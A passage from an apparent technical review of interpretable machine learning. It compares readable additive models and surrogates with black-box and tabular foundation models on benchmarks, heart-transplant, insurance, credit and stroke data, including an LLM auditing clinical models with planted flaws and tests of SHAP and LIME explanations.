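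The ranking of the methods also depends on the measure. ALE had slightly higher fidelity than partial dependence (0.71 against 0.70, a difference that could be due to chance), but partial dependence had the higher ROC-AUC. The fidelity figures include five data sets with numerical outcomes, so the two comparisons do not cover quite the same data.

Selbæk and Hammer point out that the best rebuilt predictors come close to the directly fitted additive model. They conclude that the explanations capture nearly everything an additive model could, and that the black box's remaining lead comes from interactions between inputs. This is plausible but goes beyond the evidence. The additive model they fitted uses smooth curves, so it could miss a sudden jump in risk that another additive model would capture. They also did not test additive models that include terms for selected pairs of inputs, which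 can represent some interactions.

Their black-box score is also an average. A hospital would normally try several black boxes and deploy the best one, which would probably score above 0.917, so the loss from using the additive model instead would be more than 0.017. The additive model is readable in principle, but for the spam data it has 57 curves. Selbæk and Hammer acknowledge that their measure does not assess whether a person could understand the explanation.

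### Boosted trees and tabular foundation models

The strongest competitors are now tabular foundation models, which are large neural networks trained in advance on very many tables, most of them artificial. The hospital supplies its past records as context, and the network predicts new patients' outcomes without further training.

In *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026) compared many methods on four collections of classification data. The black boxes included TabICLv2, a foundation model, and CatBoost, which builds boosted trees. The readable models included logistic regression and the explainable boosting machine (EBM), an additive model that learns its curves from many small trees. Eisenberg and colleagues also tested their own readable method, TICL³, a kind of surrogate for TabICLv2. The table gives the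 percentage of test cases each method classified correctly. The last row weights each collection by its number of data sets.

| Collection (data sets) | TabICLv2 | TICL³ | CatBoost | EBM | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-18 (69) | 87.2 | 85.6 | 84.9 | 84.0 | 76.4 |
| TabArena-Lite (38) | 88.0 | 87.7 | 86.6 | 86.5 | 80.6 |
| TALENT (181) | 83.0 | 81.7 | 79.9 | 77.9 | 73.8 |
| BeyondArena (98) | 83.9 | 83.3 | 82.4 | 82.5 | 78.0 |
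| All 386 | 84.5 | 83.4 | 82.1 | 81.0 | 76.0 |

On average, the EBM trails CatBoost by about 1 percentage point and TabICLv2 by 3.5. Foundation models have thus raised the score of the stronger classifier h, but they do not change the AUC gap of a surrogate that copies an older black box.

TICL³ comes within 1.1 points of TabICLv2, but it is readable in a weaker sense than the EBM. It first fits one linear model to TabICLv2's predictions for the whole data set. For each new case, it then finds the 400 training records that are most similar in TabICLv2's internal representation and fits a second linear model to the first model's errors on those records. The prediction is the sum of the two models' outputs. A doctor would see a different list of weights for each patient, and the list would not show why those 400 records are similar in TabICLv2's representation. TabICLv2 also has to run for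 every prediction.

On ten data sets that Eisenberg and colleagues examined more closely, the shared linear model was right in 76.1% of cases, and adding the second model raised this to 89.9%.

Part of TICL³'s shortfall on CC-18 arises because it copied a single run of TabICLv2, while the main comparison used a version that averages eight runs. In a separate test, the eight-run version scored 87.35%, the single run 87.10% and TICL³ 85.57%. Copying the weaker single run therefore accounts for 0.25 points of the 1.78-point shortfall, and errors in the copy account for the other 1.53.

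Gaps between models look larger when the outcome is a number. Eisenberg and colleagues measured each model's typical error on 119 such data sets as a fraction of the outcome's standard deviation. TabICLv2 had an error of 0.479, TICL³ 0.515, CatBoost 0.537 and the EBM 0.601. The EBM's error was 12% larger than CatBoost's and 25% larger than TabICLv2's.

Other recent work is more favourable to additive models. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026) used TabPFN, another foundation model, to find which inputs act together. They then added four of these combinations to an EBM and fitted it to the true outcomes rather than to TabPFN's predictions. On small data sets with numerical outcomes, the EBM had an average rank of about 2.3 among six models, ahead of the boosted-tree program XGBoost at 3.3 and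 behind TabPFN at 1.6. In the comparison by Eisenberg and colleagues, however, XGBoost had a slightly smaller error than the EBM. The added combinations may explain the difference, but so may the choice of data sets.

The choice of readable model also matters more for numerical outcomes. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compared readable methods on 137 data sets with numerical outcomes and 79 with two classes. For numerical outcomes, EBMs and symbolic regression (which searches for a short formula) clearly led, and linear models came near the bottom. For two classes, the EBM had a slight advantage, and most of the other methods' scores overlapped. The benchmark included no black boxes, so it cannot measure how much accuracy is lost by using a readable model. But it suggests that a study whose only readable model is linear regression will exaggerate that loss.

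### Heart attacks in a national survey

On some large data sets the gap almost disappears. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on answers from 442,067 people in a US telephone health survey. The task was to identify the 5.7% who reported a past heart attack. The table shows the ROC-AUC of five of the models.

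| Model | All 39 inputs | 37 inputs | Next year's survey (34 inputs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabICL (foundation model) | 0.8933 | 0.8440 | 0.8411 |
| CatBoost | 0.8933 | 0.8439 | 0.8410 |
| XGBoost | 0.8930 | 0.8430 | 0.8400 |
| EBM | 0.8927 | 0.8430 | 0.8395 |
| Logistic regression | 0.8911 | 0.8405 | 0.8378 |

The two inputs missing from the middle column were a diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease and a chest scan. Doctors often make that diagnosis or order that scan because the patient has had a heart attack, so these inputs partly reveal the outcome the model is meant to predict, a problem called target leakage. Removing them lowered every model's ROC-AUC by about 0.05, roughly ten times the 0.0045 gap that then separated the best of the ten models from the worst.

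Bin Tareaf and colleagues set a noninferiority margin of 0.005 before the test, which is about 1.5% of TabICL's above-chance ROC-AUC and much stricter than a 90% rule. The EBM was noninferior to all nine other models. With 37 inputs, it kept 99.7% of TabICL's above-chance ROC-AUC, and even logistic regression kept 99%. For the last column, the researchers applied the 2022 models without retraining to 430,755 people surveyed in 2023, and the EBM trailed TabICL by 0.0016. The EBM scored 88,413 people in 0.1 seconds, while TabICL took about 19 minutes.

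These EBMs are native models, not surrogates, and their predictions do not closely match those of the foundation models. The EBM's predictions correlated at about 0.99 with those of the tree-based models but only 0.83 with those of the foundation models. The difference may come partly from training, since the EBM and the tree-based models gave extra weight to the rare heart-attack cases and the foundation models did not. Such weighting can stretch the predicted probabilities without changing the order of the patients much.

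The near-tie may also be specific to this kind of task. Survey answers are a crude record of a person's health, and the outcome counts only past heart attacks that the person survived and remembered. Such noise tends to narrow the gap between simple and complex models.

### What averages can hide

The same average gap can come from very different results on individual data sets. In Selbæk and Hammer's comparison, the additive model's mean loss of 0.017 could reflect a loss of 0.017 on each of the eight data sets, or 0.136 on one and none on the others. The 2022 benchmark suggests that uneven losses are common. Selbæk and Hammer's intervals do not show how evenly the losses are spread, because they cover only the variation between random splits of the same eight data sets.

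Rankings don't show how large the accuracy gap between models is. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) maintains a public leaderboard that uses Elo ratings, as in chess. A default random forest has 1,000 points, and a lead of 400 points means an expected ten wins for every loss. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that its foundation model has reached 1,676 points, which ranks it 11th of 99 entries. At that rating, it should beat the default random forest on about 98% of data sets. But a model that won every comparison by 0.001 in ROC-AUC would get the same rating as one that won every comparison by 0.1. The leaderboard also includes the EBM, but a hospital could not work out from the EBM's rating how much accuracy it would give up by using that model.

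The choice of data sets also affects the results. Erickson and colleagues examined 1,053 data sets from earlier benchmarks and kept 51, rejecting the rest for reasons such as duplication, target leakage, artificial data or the lack of a real prediction task. The 2022 benchmark kept the simulated data in the Penn collection, whereas *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* removed it because exact formulas can favour particular methods. A simulated outcome that depends only on an interaction could easily produce one of the very large gaps in the 2022 results. Selbæk and Hammer left out one data set because partial dependence described a single support vector machine so badly that it would have dominated their averages. They acknowledge that this also removed evidence of a real failure.

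The ranking can depend on how researchers split the same records into training and test data. A random split is a fair test if a hospital wants to predict outcomes for more patients like its past ones, but if it wants to sell the model to other hospitals, the test data should come from hospitals absent from the training data. *Beyond IID* (2026), a benchmark of 142 data sets, found that foundation models led on small data sets and random splits. Boosted trees and ordinary neural networks did better when the test cases came from new groups, such as new hospitals, or when there were more than 100,000 training records. Eisenberg and colleagues limited every training set to 1,600 records, so their comparison favours foundation models, and the EBM's deficit of 3.5 points may not apply to a large hospital.

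Averages over many data sets are still good evidence against claims that readable models always predict worse than black boxes or always predict as well. In the 2022 benchmark, readable models matched or beat the best black box on 28 of the 90 data sets. For a particular hospital, the average is only a starting guess. The hospital can get a better estimate by fitting an EBM and a boosted-tree model to its own records and testing both on the kind of patients it expects to treat.

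## Surrogates built to replace a model in medicine and insurance

Benchmarks mostly compare models that nobody intends to use, but a hospital that plans to replace its black-box model with an interpretable one needs to know how the replacement would perform on its own future patients. Pigot and colleagues come close to testing this in their heart-transplant study, where they evaluate the replacements on patients from later years than those in the training data.

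### The transplant data

The study uses a US registry of 50,356 adults who received a heart between 2000 and 2022. About one in ten died within a year, and the models predict which ones. Pigot and colleagues trained on the 32,543 transplants from 2000 to 2016, chose settings on the 8,558 from 2017 to 2019, and kept the 9,255 from 2020 to 2022 for the final test.

The patients had changed by then, partly because new rules for allocating hearts came into force in 2018. The share of recipients in intensive care before the operation rose from 29.5% in the training years to 55.1% in the test years. The share on a machine that takes over the work of the heart and lungs rose from 0.6% to 6.1%.

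Pigot and colleagues started from five source models. They applied the published IMPACT score unchanged and trained a logistic regression, a neural network, a random forest and an XGBoost boosted-tree model on 22 inputs. On the test patients, the five models had ROC-AUCs between 0.619 and 0.646, which is weak but typical for this outcome.

### From a model to a points chart

The conversion works on log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a risk p, because logistic regression adds up its effects on that scale.

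1. The team reads one-input effects from the source model as partial dependence curves, using log-odds instead of probabilities, and subtracts the model's overall average from each.
2. They do the same for pairs of inputs and subtract the two single effects, which leaves the interaction. With 22 inputs there are 22 single effects and 231 pairs. They discard anything that depends on three or more inputs together.
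3. They fit a logistic regression to the recorded deaths, using the values of these effects as its inputs. A penalty pushes the weights of unhelpful effects to zero.
4. They draw the surviving effects as a chart, on which one point stands for 0.1 of log-odds.

The chart's prediction for a patient x is therefore

$$\text{log-odds} = \beta_0 + \sum_k \beta_k\, \phi_k(x)$$

where the source model determines each effect φ and the recorded deaths determine each weight β.

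One of the shorter charts is illustrated with an invented high-risk patient. Being on a ventilator adds 9.4 points, poor kidney function 7.2 and congenital heart disease 6.4. All ten entries add up to 39.8 points, or 3.98 in log-odds. Adding the chart's starting value of −2.24 gives 1.74, a risk of about 85%. A doctor who doubts that figure can see which entries produced it.

### Why the charts are hybrids

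Pigot and colleagues use the recorded deaths as the target in step 3, whereas a pure imitation would use the source model's predictions. A chart can therefore drop an effect that the source model relies on, or give it a different weight.

IMPACT predicted about 1,340 deaths among the test patients, but 859 died. Its chart predicted about 1,000 deaths and also ranked patients slightly better.

Because of this refitting, the AUC gaps in this study combine a loss from the simpler form with a gain from refitting to the outcomes. The gain can hide the loss, so the gaps do not measure the accuracy lost through imitation alone. Pigot and colleagues describe a version without refitting as an alternative when a hospital must reproduce a model that a regulator has approved, but they have not compared the two versions.

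The charts' curves, like all partial dependence curves, can mislead when inputs are correlated, and the weights in step 3 can correct only their scale. Pigot and colleagues argue that serious distortion is unlikely because the charts still worked on later patients. That result supports the charts' accuracy, but a chart could rank patients well and still show a doctor a misleading curve for one input.

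### Results on later patients

Each chart had to pass the 90% test for retained discrimination. The table gives the AUCs on the test patients and, in brackets, the number of effects in each chart.

| Source model | Source AUC | Largest loss allowed | Full chart | Shortened chart | Shortened chart, shapes relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMPACT | 0.619 | 0.012 | 0.630 (9), passed | 0.601 (5), failed | 0.620 (5), failed |
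| Logistic regression | 0.620 | 0.012 | 0.625 (21), passed | 0.611 (9), failed | 0.625 (9), passed |
| Neural network | 0.645 | 0.015 | 0.646 (30), passed | 0.636 (10), failed | 0.641 (10), failed |
| Random forest | 0.642 | 0.014 | 0.641 (22), passed | 0.621 (8), failed | 0.624 (8), failed |
| XGBoost | 0.646 | 0.015 | 0.644 (26), passed | 0.635 (11), failed | 0.646 (11), passed |

All five full charts passed, with changes in AUC from −0.003 for XGBoost to +0.011 for IMPACT. The allowed loss of a tenth is small, only 0.012 on 0.119 and 0.015 on 0.146.

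The test was strict enough to rule out a plain logistic regression as a substitute for XGBoost. The regression's AUC of 0.620 keeps 82% of XGBoost's margin above chance. In Selbæk and Hammer's benchmark, a linear model kept 92% of the average black box's margin above chance.

But the charts had little predictive accuracy to preserve. The full charts had Brier scores of 0.083 or 0.084 (lower is better), and giving every test patient the average death rate would produce a score of 0.084.

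The shortened charts contain no interactions. For each source model, the team chose the smallest chart that reached the 90% mark on the 2017–2019 patients, without a margin for error. None passed on new patients, which is unsurprising because charts chosen this way barely reach the mark. Three, from the logistic regression, the neural network and XGBoost, kept more than 90% by the best estimate, but their intervals extended too low to pass.

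The team then relearned the shape of each remaining effect by training a small neural network on only that effect's input and the recorded deaths, and drew the charts again. Two of the five now passed, and the neural network's chart missed by only 0.0003 at the lower end of its interval.

Pigot and colleagues attribute the improvement to removing traces of complex interactions, which a short chart cannot represent. That cannot fully explain it, because the logistic regression has no interactions and its shortened chart also improved, from 0.611 to 0.625. In that case, the chart more likely improved because relearning allowed curves in place of straight lines. A longer chart from the same logistic regression reached 0.645 after its shapes were relearned, compared with 0.620 for the regression itself. That chart kept only the regression's list of inputs, so it was close to a native interpretable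 model.

### The native models

Pigot and colleagues also fitted three additive models directly to the deaths. An EBM scored 0.647 and a model with smooth curves scored 0.645, matching the best black boxes. The third, which learns each curve with a small neural network, scored only 0.615.

The smooth-curve model has no interactions, yet it trails XGBoost by only 0.001, so interactions evidently add very little to the prediction of these deaths. This makes the study an easy case for charts built from one- and two-input effects. It provides little evidence about how such charts would perform for black boxes that depend heavily on combinations of inputs.

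Pigot and colleagues reply that native models serve a different purpose. That is a fair description of their aim but a weak reason to prefer the charts in this study. Four of the five source models existed only because the team had trained them, so no hospital relied on them. IMPACT is the exception, but converting it required thousands of patients with recorded outcomes, and the additive models fitted to such records beat the IMPACT chart by 0.015 and 0.017.

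A chart also does not inherit its source model's validation. If the IMPACT chart predicts about 340 fewer deaths than IMPACT for the same patients, a hospital would have to validate it as a new model. The case for a chart would be stronger if it purely imitated its source model, and a hospital could also build such a chart without recorded outcomes.

The charts may still be easier to use. The EBM has 42 effects, while the neural network's relearned chart has ten, with no detectable disadvantage in AUC. However, the smooth-curve model has only 22 effects, and the team did not try to shorten either native model. Short points charts can also be learned without a black box. *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores* (Georgantas and Richiardi, 2026) builds them directly from the data with a form of boosting. On classification tasks, these scores needed 60% fewer rules on average than those of AutoScore, an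 existing method, and predicted competitively.

### An earlier case in insurance pricing

Insurers in many countries have to justify their prices to a regulator, and they usually set them with a generalised linear model (GLM). A GLM for claim counts multiplies the expected number of claims by a fixed factor for each characteristic of a driver. *Boosting insights in insurance tariff plans with tree-based machine learning methods* (2019) found that boosted trees predicted better than GLMs, and suggested approximating the trees with a GLM that an insurer could deploy.

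*When stakes are high* did this for six motor insurance portfolios, with 67,856 to 677,925 policyholders each. The method computes the boosted trees' partial dependence curves and groups values with similar effects, for example sorting 41 makes of car into 11 groups. It treats important interactions the same way and then fits a GLM to the groups. Like the transplant charts, this GLM is a hybrid, because its groups come from the black box but its factors are fitted to the recorded claims.

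The paper measures accuracy by Poisson deviance, an error score for counts. If yᵢ is a driver's number of claims and ŷᵢ the prediction, then

$$D = \frac{2}{n}\sum_i \left[\, y_i \ln\frac{y_i}{\hat{y}_i} - (y_i - \hat{y}_i) \right]$$

and lower is better. A prediction of 0.1 claims adds 0.1 to the sum for a driver who has none and about 1.4 for a driver who has one. The table shows how far each surrogate's deviance exceeded that of the boosted trees, and how closely it matched their predictions.

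| Surrogate | Fitted to | Average excess deviance | Range over six portfolios | Average fidelity (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM on the black box's groups | Recorded claims | 0.64% | 0.03–1.80% | 0.90 |
| Decision tree, up to four questions deep | Black box's predictions | 1.97% | 0.25–4.82% | 0.78 |
| Linear model | Black box's predictions | 4.79% | 0.07–18.39% | 0.75 |

The GLM matched the black box better than the two surrogates that directly imitated it. But it also had many more groups and interactions, so this does not show that fitting to outcomes is better than imitation. A fairer test would fit the same GLM to the black box's predictions. The evaluation describes no separate test set, so the percentages may not hold for new policies.

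An excess of 0.64% can make the loss of accuracy look smaller than it is, because most of the deviance comes from accidents that no model can foresee. Comparing AUCs without first subtracting 0.5, the score for random guessing, is misleading in the same way. *Model Transparency and Interpretability* (2022) reports test deviances of 33.86 for a baseline model, 32.17 for the best GLM and 31.29 for XGBoost. The GLM's deviance is only 2.8% higher than XGBoost's, yet the GLM achieves only about two-thirds of XGBoost's improvement over the baseline.

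In the Norwegian portfolio, the GLM predicts 72% more claims for women than for men. EU rules do not allow insurers to use sex in commercial prices, and because the GLM is readable, an insurer can find that factor at once and remove it.

### Later work in pricing and credit

*Neural networks for insurance pricing with frequency and severity data* (2023) applied the same method to a stronger black box, which combines boosted trees with a neural network. Unlike the earlier paper, it also compared the surrogate with a GLM built directly from the data, scoring them on policies left out of the fitting.

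| Portfolio | Deviance of direct GLM | Deviance of surrogate GLM | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian | 0.3817 | 0.3805 | No |
| Belgian | 0.5314 | 0.5308 | No |
| French | 0.2761 | 0.2738 | Yes |

Using a black box to build the surrogate may therefore have helped, but the benefit is clear only on the largest portfolio. There the surrogate used 17 effects, including nine interactions, while the direct GLM used six effects. Some of the gain may come from the interactions, which an analyst could have added without a black box. The interactions also make the model harder to follow, and *Towards Explainability of Machine Learning Models in Insurance Pricing* (2020) warns that many people would call a GLM with enough of them a black box.

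Small average differences can also hide large differences for individuals. For one high-risk French driver, the black box predicted 0.519 claims and the surrogate 0.361, which is 30% fewer. An insurer that switched to the surrogate would undercharge this driver if the black box is right.

In consumer credit, logistic regression is still the standard for regulated lenders, according to *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026). The paper cites a comparison of 41 classifiers in which combinations of many models gained 0.03 to 0.05 in AUC. It also describes penalised logistic tree regression, a hybrid that resembles the transplant charts and adds effects from boosted trees to a logistic regression.

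Natively interpretable models can be competitive in credit too. In *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (2026), a logistic regression that treats a borrower's daily history as a curve scored 0.8996, against 0.8940 for XGBoost and 0.8902 for a standard logistic regression. Its lead over XGBoost was not statistically significant. Using month-end instead of daily data, the same method scored 0.8920, so most of its gain over the standard model came from more detailed records.

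A lender that keeps its boosted trees must explain each refusal another way. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) shows that the main reason for a refusal can depend on which approved applicants the lender uses for comparison. In one case, heavy use of credit became the main reason once the comparison group had payment histories more like the applicant's. A conventional scorecard avoids much of this problem because it assigns fixed points to each characteristic.

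### What later patients can and cannot show

In the transplant study, the random forest's advantage over its full chart almost disappeared on new patients. On the training data, the forest had an AUC of 0.713 and the chart 0.671, so the chart kept only 80% of the forest's above-chance AUC. On the patients from 2020 to 2022, the forest scored 0.642 and the chart 0.641. Most of the forest's advantage on the training data probably came from memorising noise, which an ordinary test set would probably have revealed as well.

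Testing on data from later years shows whether models still work as medicine changes, something the random splits in most benchmarks don't test. The charts ranked patients by risk as well as before, although the later patients were much sicker before surgery. Calibration was less stable. Every source model and chart predicted 9% to 56% too many deaths, so a hospital would have to recalibrate any of them before using the probabilities.

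All the patients came from one national registry, so the results may not apply in other countries. Every model ranked Black patients less accurately than white patients, with AUCs 0.030 to 0.069 lower. Converting the models to charts did not measurably change these differences, although the study could easily have missed a change of 0.02. Pigot and colleagues attribute the differences to the inputs and the patient group.

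The study did not test whether doctors make better decisions with a chart. A transplant team might spot an implausible effect and discount it, or it might trust a weak prediction more because it can see the arithmetic. Pigot and colleagues call for prospective studies of how teams use the charts and what happens to their patients. To isolate the value of transparency, such a study would need to compare teams that have the chart, teams that have the original model's risk estimate, and teams that have neither.

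## Tests in which the right answer is known

Nobody knows the correct explanation of the hospital's network, so a proposed explanation can't be checked against it. Researchers therefore build test cases in which they know the answer beforehand. Some plant a flaw in a model and see whether an auditor finds it. Others explain a model that is already readable and compare the explanation with the model, or damage an explanation on purpose and check whether its quality score gets worse.

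### Planted flaws in stroke models

In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) tested whether a large language model, an AI system that writes text and code, can audit medical prediction models. They used records from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients in the 1990s. They trained a logistic regression, an EBM, boosted trees and a neural network on the earlier patients, once to predict death within six months and once to predict death or dependency at six months. They then made three flawed copies of each of these eight clean models, 24 in all.

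Every flaw is a function δ that they added to the model's log-odds:

$$f'(x) = f(x) + \delta(x)$$

- A subgroup flaw subtracts 1 for patients who meet two or three conditions, such as being at least 80 and having a particular stroke syndrome. It turns a predicted risk of 30% into 14%.
- A reversal flips the effect of an established risk factor, so that drowsiness, for example, lowers the predicted risk.
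- A step adds or subtracts 1 above an arbitrary cut point, such as a systolic blood pressure of 159.

The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model. It could run code and request predictions for patients it made up, but it could not see inside the models or read any patient's record. Its task was to produce a surrogate, a list of problems and a list of unexpected relationships. The prompt named the three kinds of problem but did not mention that anyone had planted flaws. Astra audited each model three times in separate sessions, and a program marked the answers by rules that Liu and Yang had set before the first run.

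Astra's surrogates had an average fidelity (R² on the models' log-odds) of 0.976, compared with 0.959 for an analyst's additive surrogate with two interactions. But Astra's surrogates had a median of 128 terms, about 25 of them products of two inputs, while the analyst's had 42. Liu and Yang concede that no clinician could take in one of Astra's surrogates at a glance. A surrogate three times as long should match the model better, and they did not test an Astra surrogate limited to 42 terms, so the comparison is weak evidence of which is better at explaining a model briefly.

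The average also hides differences between kinds of model. Astra's surrogates were off by an average of only 0.010 in log-odds for the logistic regressions but 0.269 for the neural networks, which is about 7 percentage points for a patient whose risk is near 50%.

Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. Its three runs on each model always agreed, so it in effect found the flaw in 23 of 24 models, with a 95% interval from 80% to 99%. It missed only the smallest reversal. A script that Liu and Yang wrote for the task, which also used only queries, found all 24 flaws. The script had an unfair advantage because they knew the three kinds of flaw and gave it a list of established risk factors. Astra had to devise its own search and supply its own medical knowledge.

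### Long lists of problems

Astra also reported 1,132 other problems, about 12 per run. Of the 1,089 that a program could check, 60% failed the rule set in advance, which generally required an average effect of at least 0.25 in log-odds. When Liu and Yang re-examined these failures afterwards, they found that most were real features of the model that were small or applied only to some patients. They could not find the remaining 164 (15% of all the checkable problems) in the model.

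Astra listed many more problems for the EBMs (22.5 per run) than for the logistic regressions (1.5 per run). An EBM's curves consist of many small steps, so a long list of them describes the model correctly but is of little use as a list of faults.

In 68 of the 69 successful runs, the planted flaw was the first problem on the list. But 21 of the 24 runs on clean models also listed at least one problem, and in 11 of those 21, the model did not have the first problem listed. A hospital does not know beforehand whether its model is clean, so it would have to check even the first problem. That check is relatively easy, because it takes more queries to the model but no data on patient outcomes.

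### A faithful copy includes the noise

From the eight clean models, Astra read out 601 relationships that were not on a list of established risk factors. Liu and Yang tested each one on the recorded outcomes of patients who joined the trial after the training period. They counted a relationship as confirmed if a regression that adjusted for all 25 inputs gave an effect in the stated direction, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. About 2.5% of nonexistent relationships would pass this test by chance.

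The table compares Astra's list with three others. The regression scan searches the training records directly, without a black box. The last column covers only relationships that had already passed the same test on the training patients.

| Source | Relationships | Held in later patients | Held, after the check on training patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | 601 | 11% | 33% |
| Regression scan | 101 | 28% | 30% |
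| Strongest interactions in the models | 348 | 10% | 23% |
| Random pairs of inputs | 348 | 6% | 12% |

The scan's 28% is not directly comparable with Astra's 11%, because the scan listed only its strongest candidates. After the check on training patients, the two did about equally well. When each relationship is counted once per outcome, 19 of Astra's passed both tests, and the scan had also found 16 of those. Reading the models therefore revealed little about stroke that an ordinary search of the data would have missed.

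Noise in the models, rather than Astra's reading of them, probably explains why so few relationships held. The surrogates matched the models closely, and the strongest interactions, which a program computed from the models without Astra, held just as rarely. Even on the patients used to train the models, only 103 of the 601 relationships passed the test. The extra structure in the more complicated models also did not improve their predictions. The logistic regressions had a ROC-AUC of 0.794 for both outcomes, compared with 0.792 for the boosted trees and 0.789 to 0.791 for the neural networks.

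Some of the relationships that failed may still be real, because a test on about 7,600 patients can miss small effects. An earlier experiment avoided this problem by using simulated patients. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, wrote the formula that decided who died, so they knew every true relationship. In some of the simulations, none of ten laboratory values had any effect on death. When Astra could run code, its surrogates of networks trained on these data had a fidelity of 0.91 to 0.98. Astra still listed three to eight "unexpected" relationships in each run, typically a change of 0.3 to 0.5 in log-odds across the range of one laboratory value. A change of 0.4 would raise a risk from 50% to about 60%. The networks did contain these relationships, and the surrogates gave their size correctly, but they were not in the formula.

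As the algebra of least squares predicts, a surrogate also copies the black box's errors wherever its form allows, and one with 128 terms can copy much of that error. Higher fidelity can therefore mean more copied noise. The surrogate should include this noise when the goal is to learn what the model does to patients, because the noise affects their predictions, but it misleads someone who hopes to learn about the disease.

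Retraining the network does not reliably expose such patterns. In another simulation, the formula raised the risk when one laboratory value exceeded a threshold. Three networks trained on different resamples of the same patients also learned the same false interactions between that value and others, which the formula did not contain.

### Explanations of readable models

When a model is already readable, researchers can check an explainer's output against the model's own terms. Bin Tareaf and colleagues did this with the EBM from their heart-attack survey. They calculated each input's overall importance from its curves, then ran two explainers, LIME and KernelSHAP, on the EBM as if it were a black box. KernelSHAP estimates SHAP values from queries alone.

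The test used Kendall's τ to compare each method's ranking of the inputs with the true ranking. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. KernelSHAP reached 0.72 with 25 samples and 0.87 with 500. LIME levelled off near 0.63, which means that it ordered about 81% of pairs correctly. Its ten most important inputs had a Jaccard overlap (the number of items on both lists divided by the number on either) of 0.45 with the true ten, which corresponds to about six shared inputs.

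Since more samples did not help, LIME's error must be mostly systematic. Part of it may come from how the researchers coded the data for LIME. They turned categories, including the survey respondent's state, into whole numbers. LIME's linear model then has to fit a single, meaningless slope to the state codes, while an EBM can give each state its own effect.

The team also reports a τ of 0.88 for TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for tree-based models. That figure compares TreeSHAP's explanation of XGBoost with the EBM's importances. Some of the disagreement may come from differences between the two models, so the figure does not measure TreeSHAP's error.

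Other tests on readable models also favour SHAP over LIME. *Quantifying Explainability in NLP and Analyzing Algorithms for Performance-Explainability Tradeoff* (2021) compared both with a logistic regression on clinical text. SHAP's list of the most important words matched the regression's almost exactly, while LIME's list shared only two words with the regression's. In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) tested five explainers on 2,000 artificial formulas and on additive models trained on real data. They measured error by cosine distance, which is zero when the explained and true contributions have the same proportions. On the real tabular data, SHAP's error was at most 0.003, while LIME's ranged from 0.06 to 0.95.

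SHAP has a built-in advantage when the model being explained is additive, meaning that its inputs do not interact. In such a model, an input's SHAP value is by definition its true effect minus that effect's average, so SHAP can fail only through estimation error. The artificial formulas were harder because many contained interactions, and every explainer got worse as Carmichael and Scheirer added more interactions. SHAP's near-perfect scores on additive models therefore do not show that it would explain a network equally well.

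Even an exact answer key needs translating. Suppose a model adds 0.05 to the log-odds for each year of age, the average patient is 60, and the standard deviation of age is 15 years. All of the following numbers correctly describe the effect of age for a 70-year-old:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| The model's coefficient | 0.05 per year |
| The term's full contribution | 0.05 × 70 = 3.5 |
| SHAP value | 0.05 × (70 − 60) = 0.5 |
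| LIME's weight on standardised age | 0.05 × 15 = 0.75 |

Carmichael and Scheirer point out that earlier studies scored LIME and SHAP by comparing their explanations with raw coefficients, which makes even a perfect explanation look wrong.

They also found that explanations whose contributions add up to accurate predictions are not always faithful. If age contributes 0.3 to a patient's log-odds and blood pressure 0.1, an explanation that swaps the two numbers still gives the right total. Selbæk and Hammer's method has this weakness because it judges explanations by rebuilt predictions. Making the same swap for every patient would usually spoil the rebuilt curves, but this method could miss errors between two closely correlated inputs.

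### Damaged explanations

Selbæk and Hammer tested their own score and five established ones by deliberately damaging explanations. One method was to add random noise to the curves behind their rebuilt predictors, with a standard deviation of half, one or two times the curve's own. The other was to shuffle the curve's values, so that the effect of being 40 might end up at age 80. Shuffling keeps the size of every effect and destroys only its connection to the input.

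The fidelity (R²) of the predictors rebuilt from SHAP fell from 0.80 to −0.42 after shuffling. A negative R² means that the rebuilt predictor did worse than predicting the model's average output for every case.

A valid quality score should rate the intact explanation above the damaged one. The table shows how often each score did so. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Score | What it measures | Noise 0.5 | Noise 1 | Noise 2 | Shuffled |
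|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | Whether attributions match the change in output when inputs revert to their averages | 94.0% | 98.7% | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| Rebuilt predictor (R²) | Whether the curves add up to the model's predictions | 93.2% | 96.2% | 98.1% | 99.5% |
| Max-sensitivity | How much the explanation changes when the case changes slightly | 95.7% | 95.9% | 96.1% | 95.6% |
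| Infidelity | Error in predicting how the output responds to small random changes | 75.7% | 88.7% | 96.2% | 34.7% |
| Sparseness | How unevenly the attributions are spread over the inputs | 36.8% | 36.1% | 36.4% | 29.1% |
| Complexity | How widely the attributions are spread over the inputs (lower is better) | 34.1% | 33.3% | 33.8% | 28.3% |

The first three scores ranked the explanations reliably, and the small difference between the top two could be due to chance. Infidelity handled noise fairly well, but it rated the shuffled explanation above the intact one about two-thirds of the time. Selbæk and Hammer attribute this to infidelity's dependence on the size of the attributions, which shuffling preserves.

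The damaged explanation scored better on complexity and sparseness at every level. Neither metric is meant to measure faithfulness. Explanations score better on both when they concentrate on a few inputs, and random noise tends to inflate the importance of one input at the expense of the others. A hospital that used either score to choose between explanations would often pick the worse one.

Max-sensitivity passed, but probably only because the test damaged the curves with noise and shuffling, which make them jagged and so less stable. It measures an explanation's stability without comparing the explanation with the model. Flattening a curve would also damage it, but would not make it less stable. An explanation that gave every patient the same attributions would be perfectly stable but uninformative.

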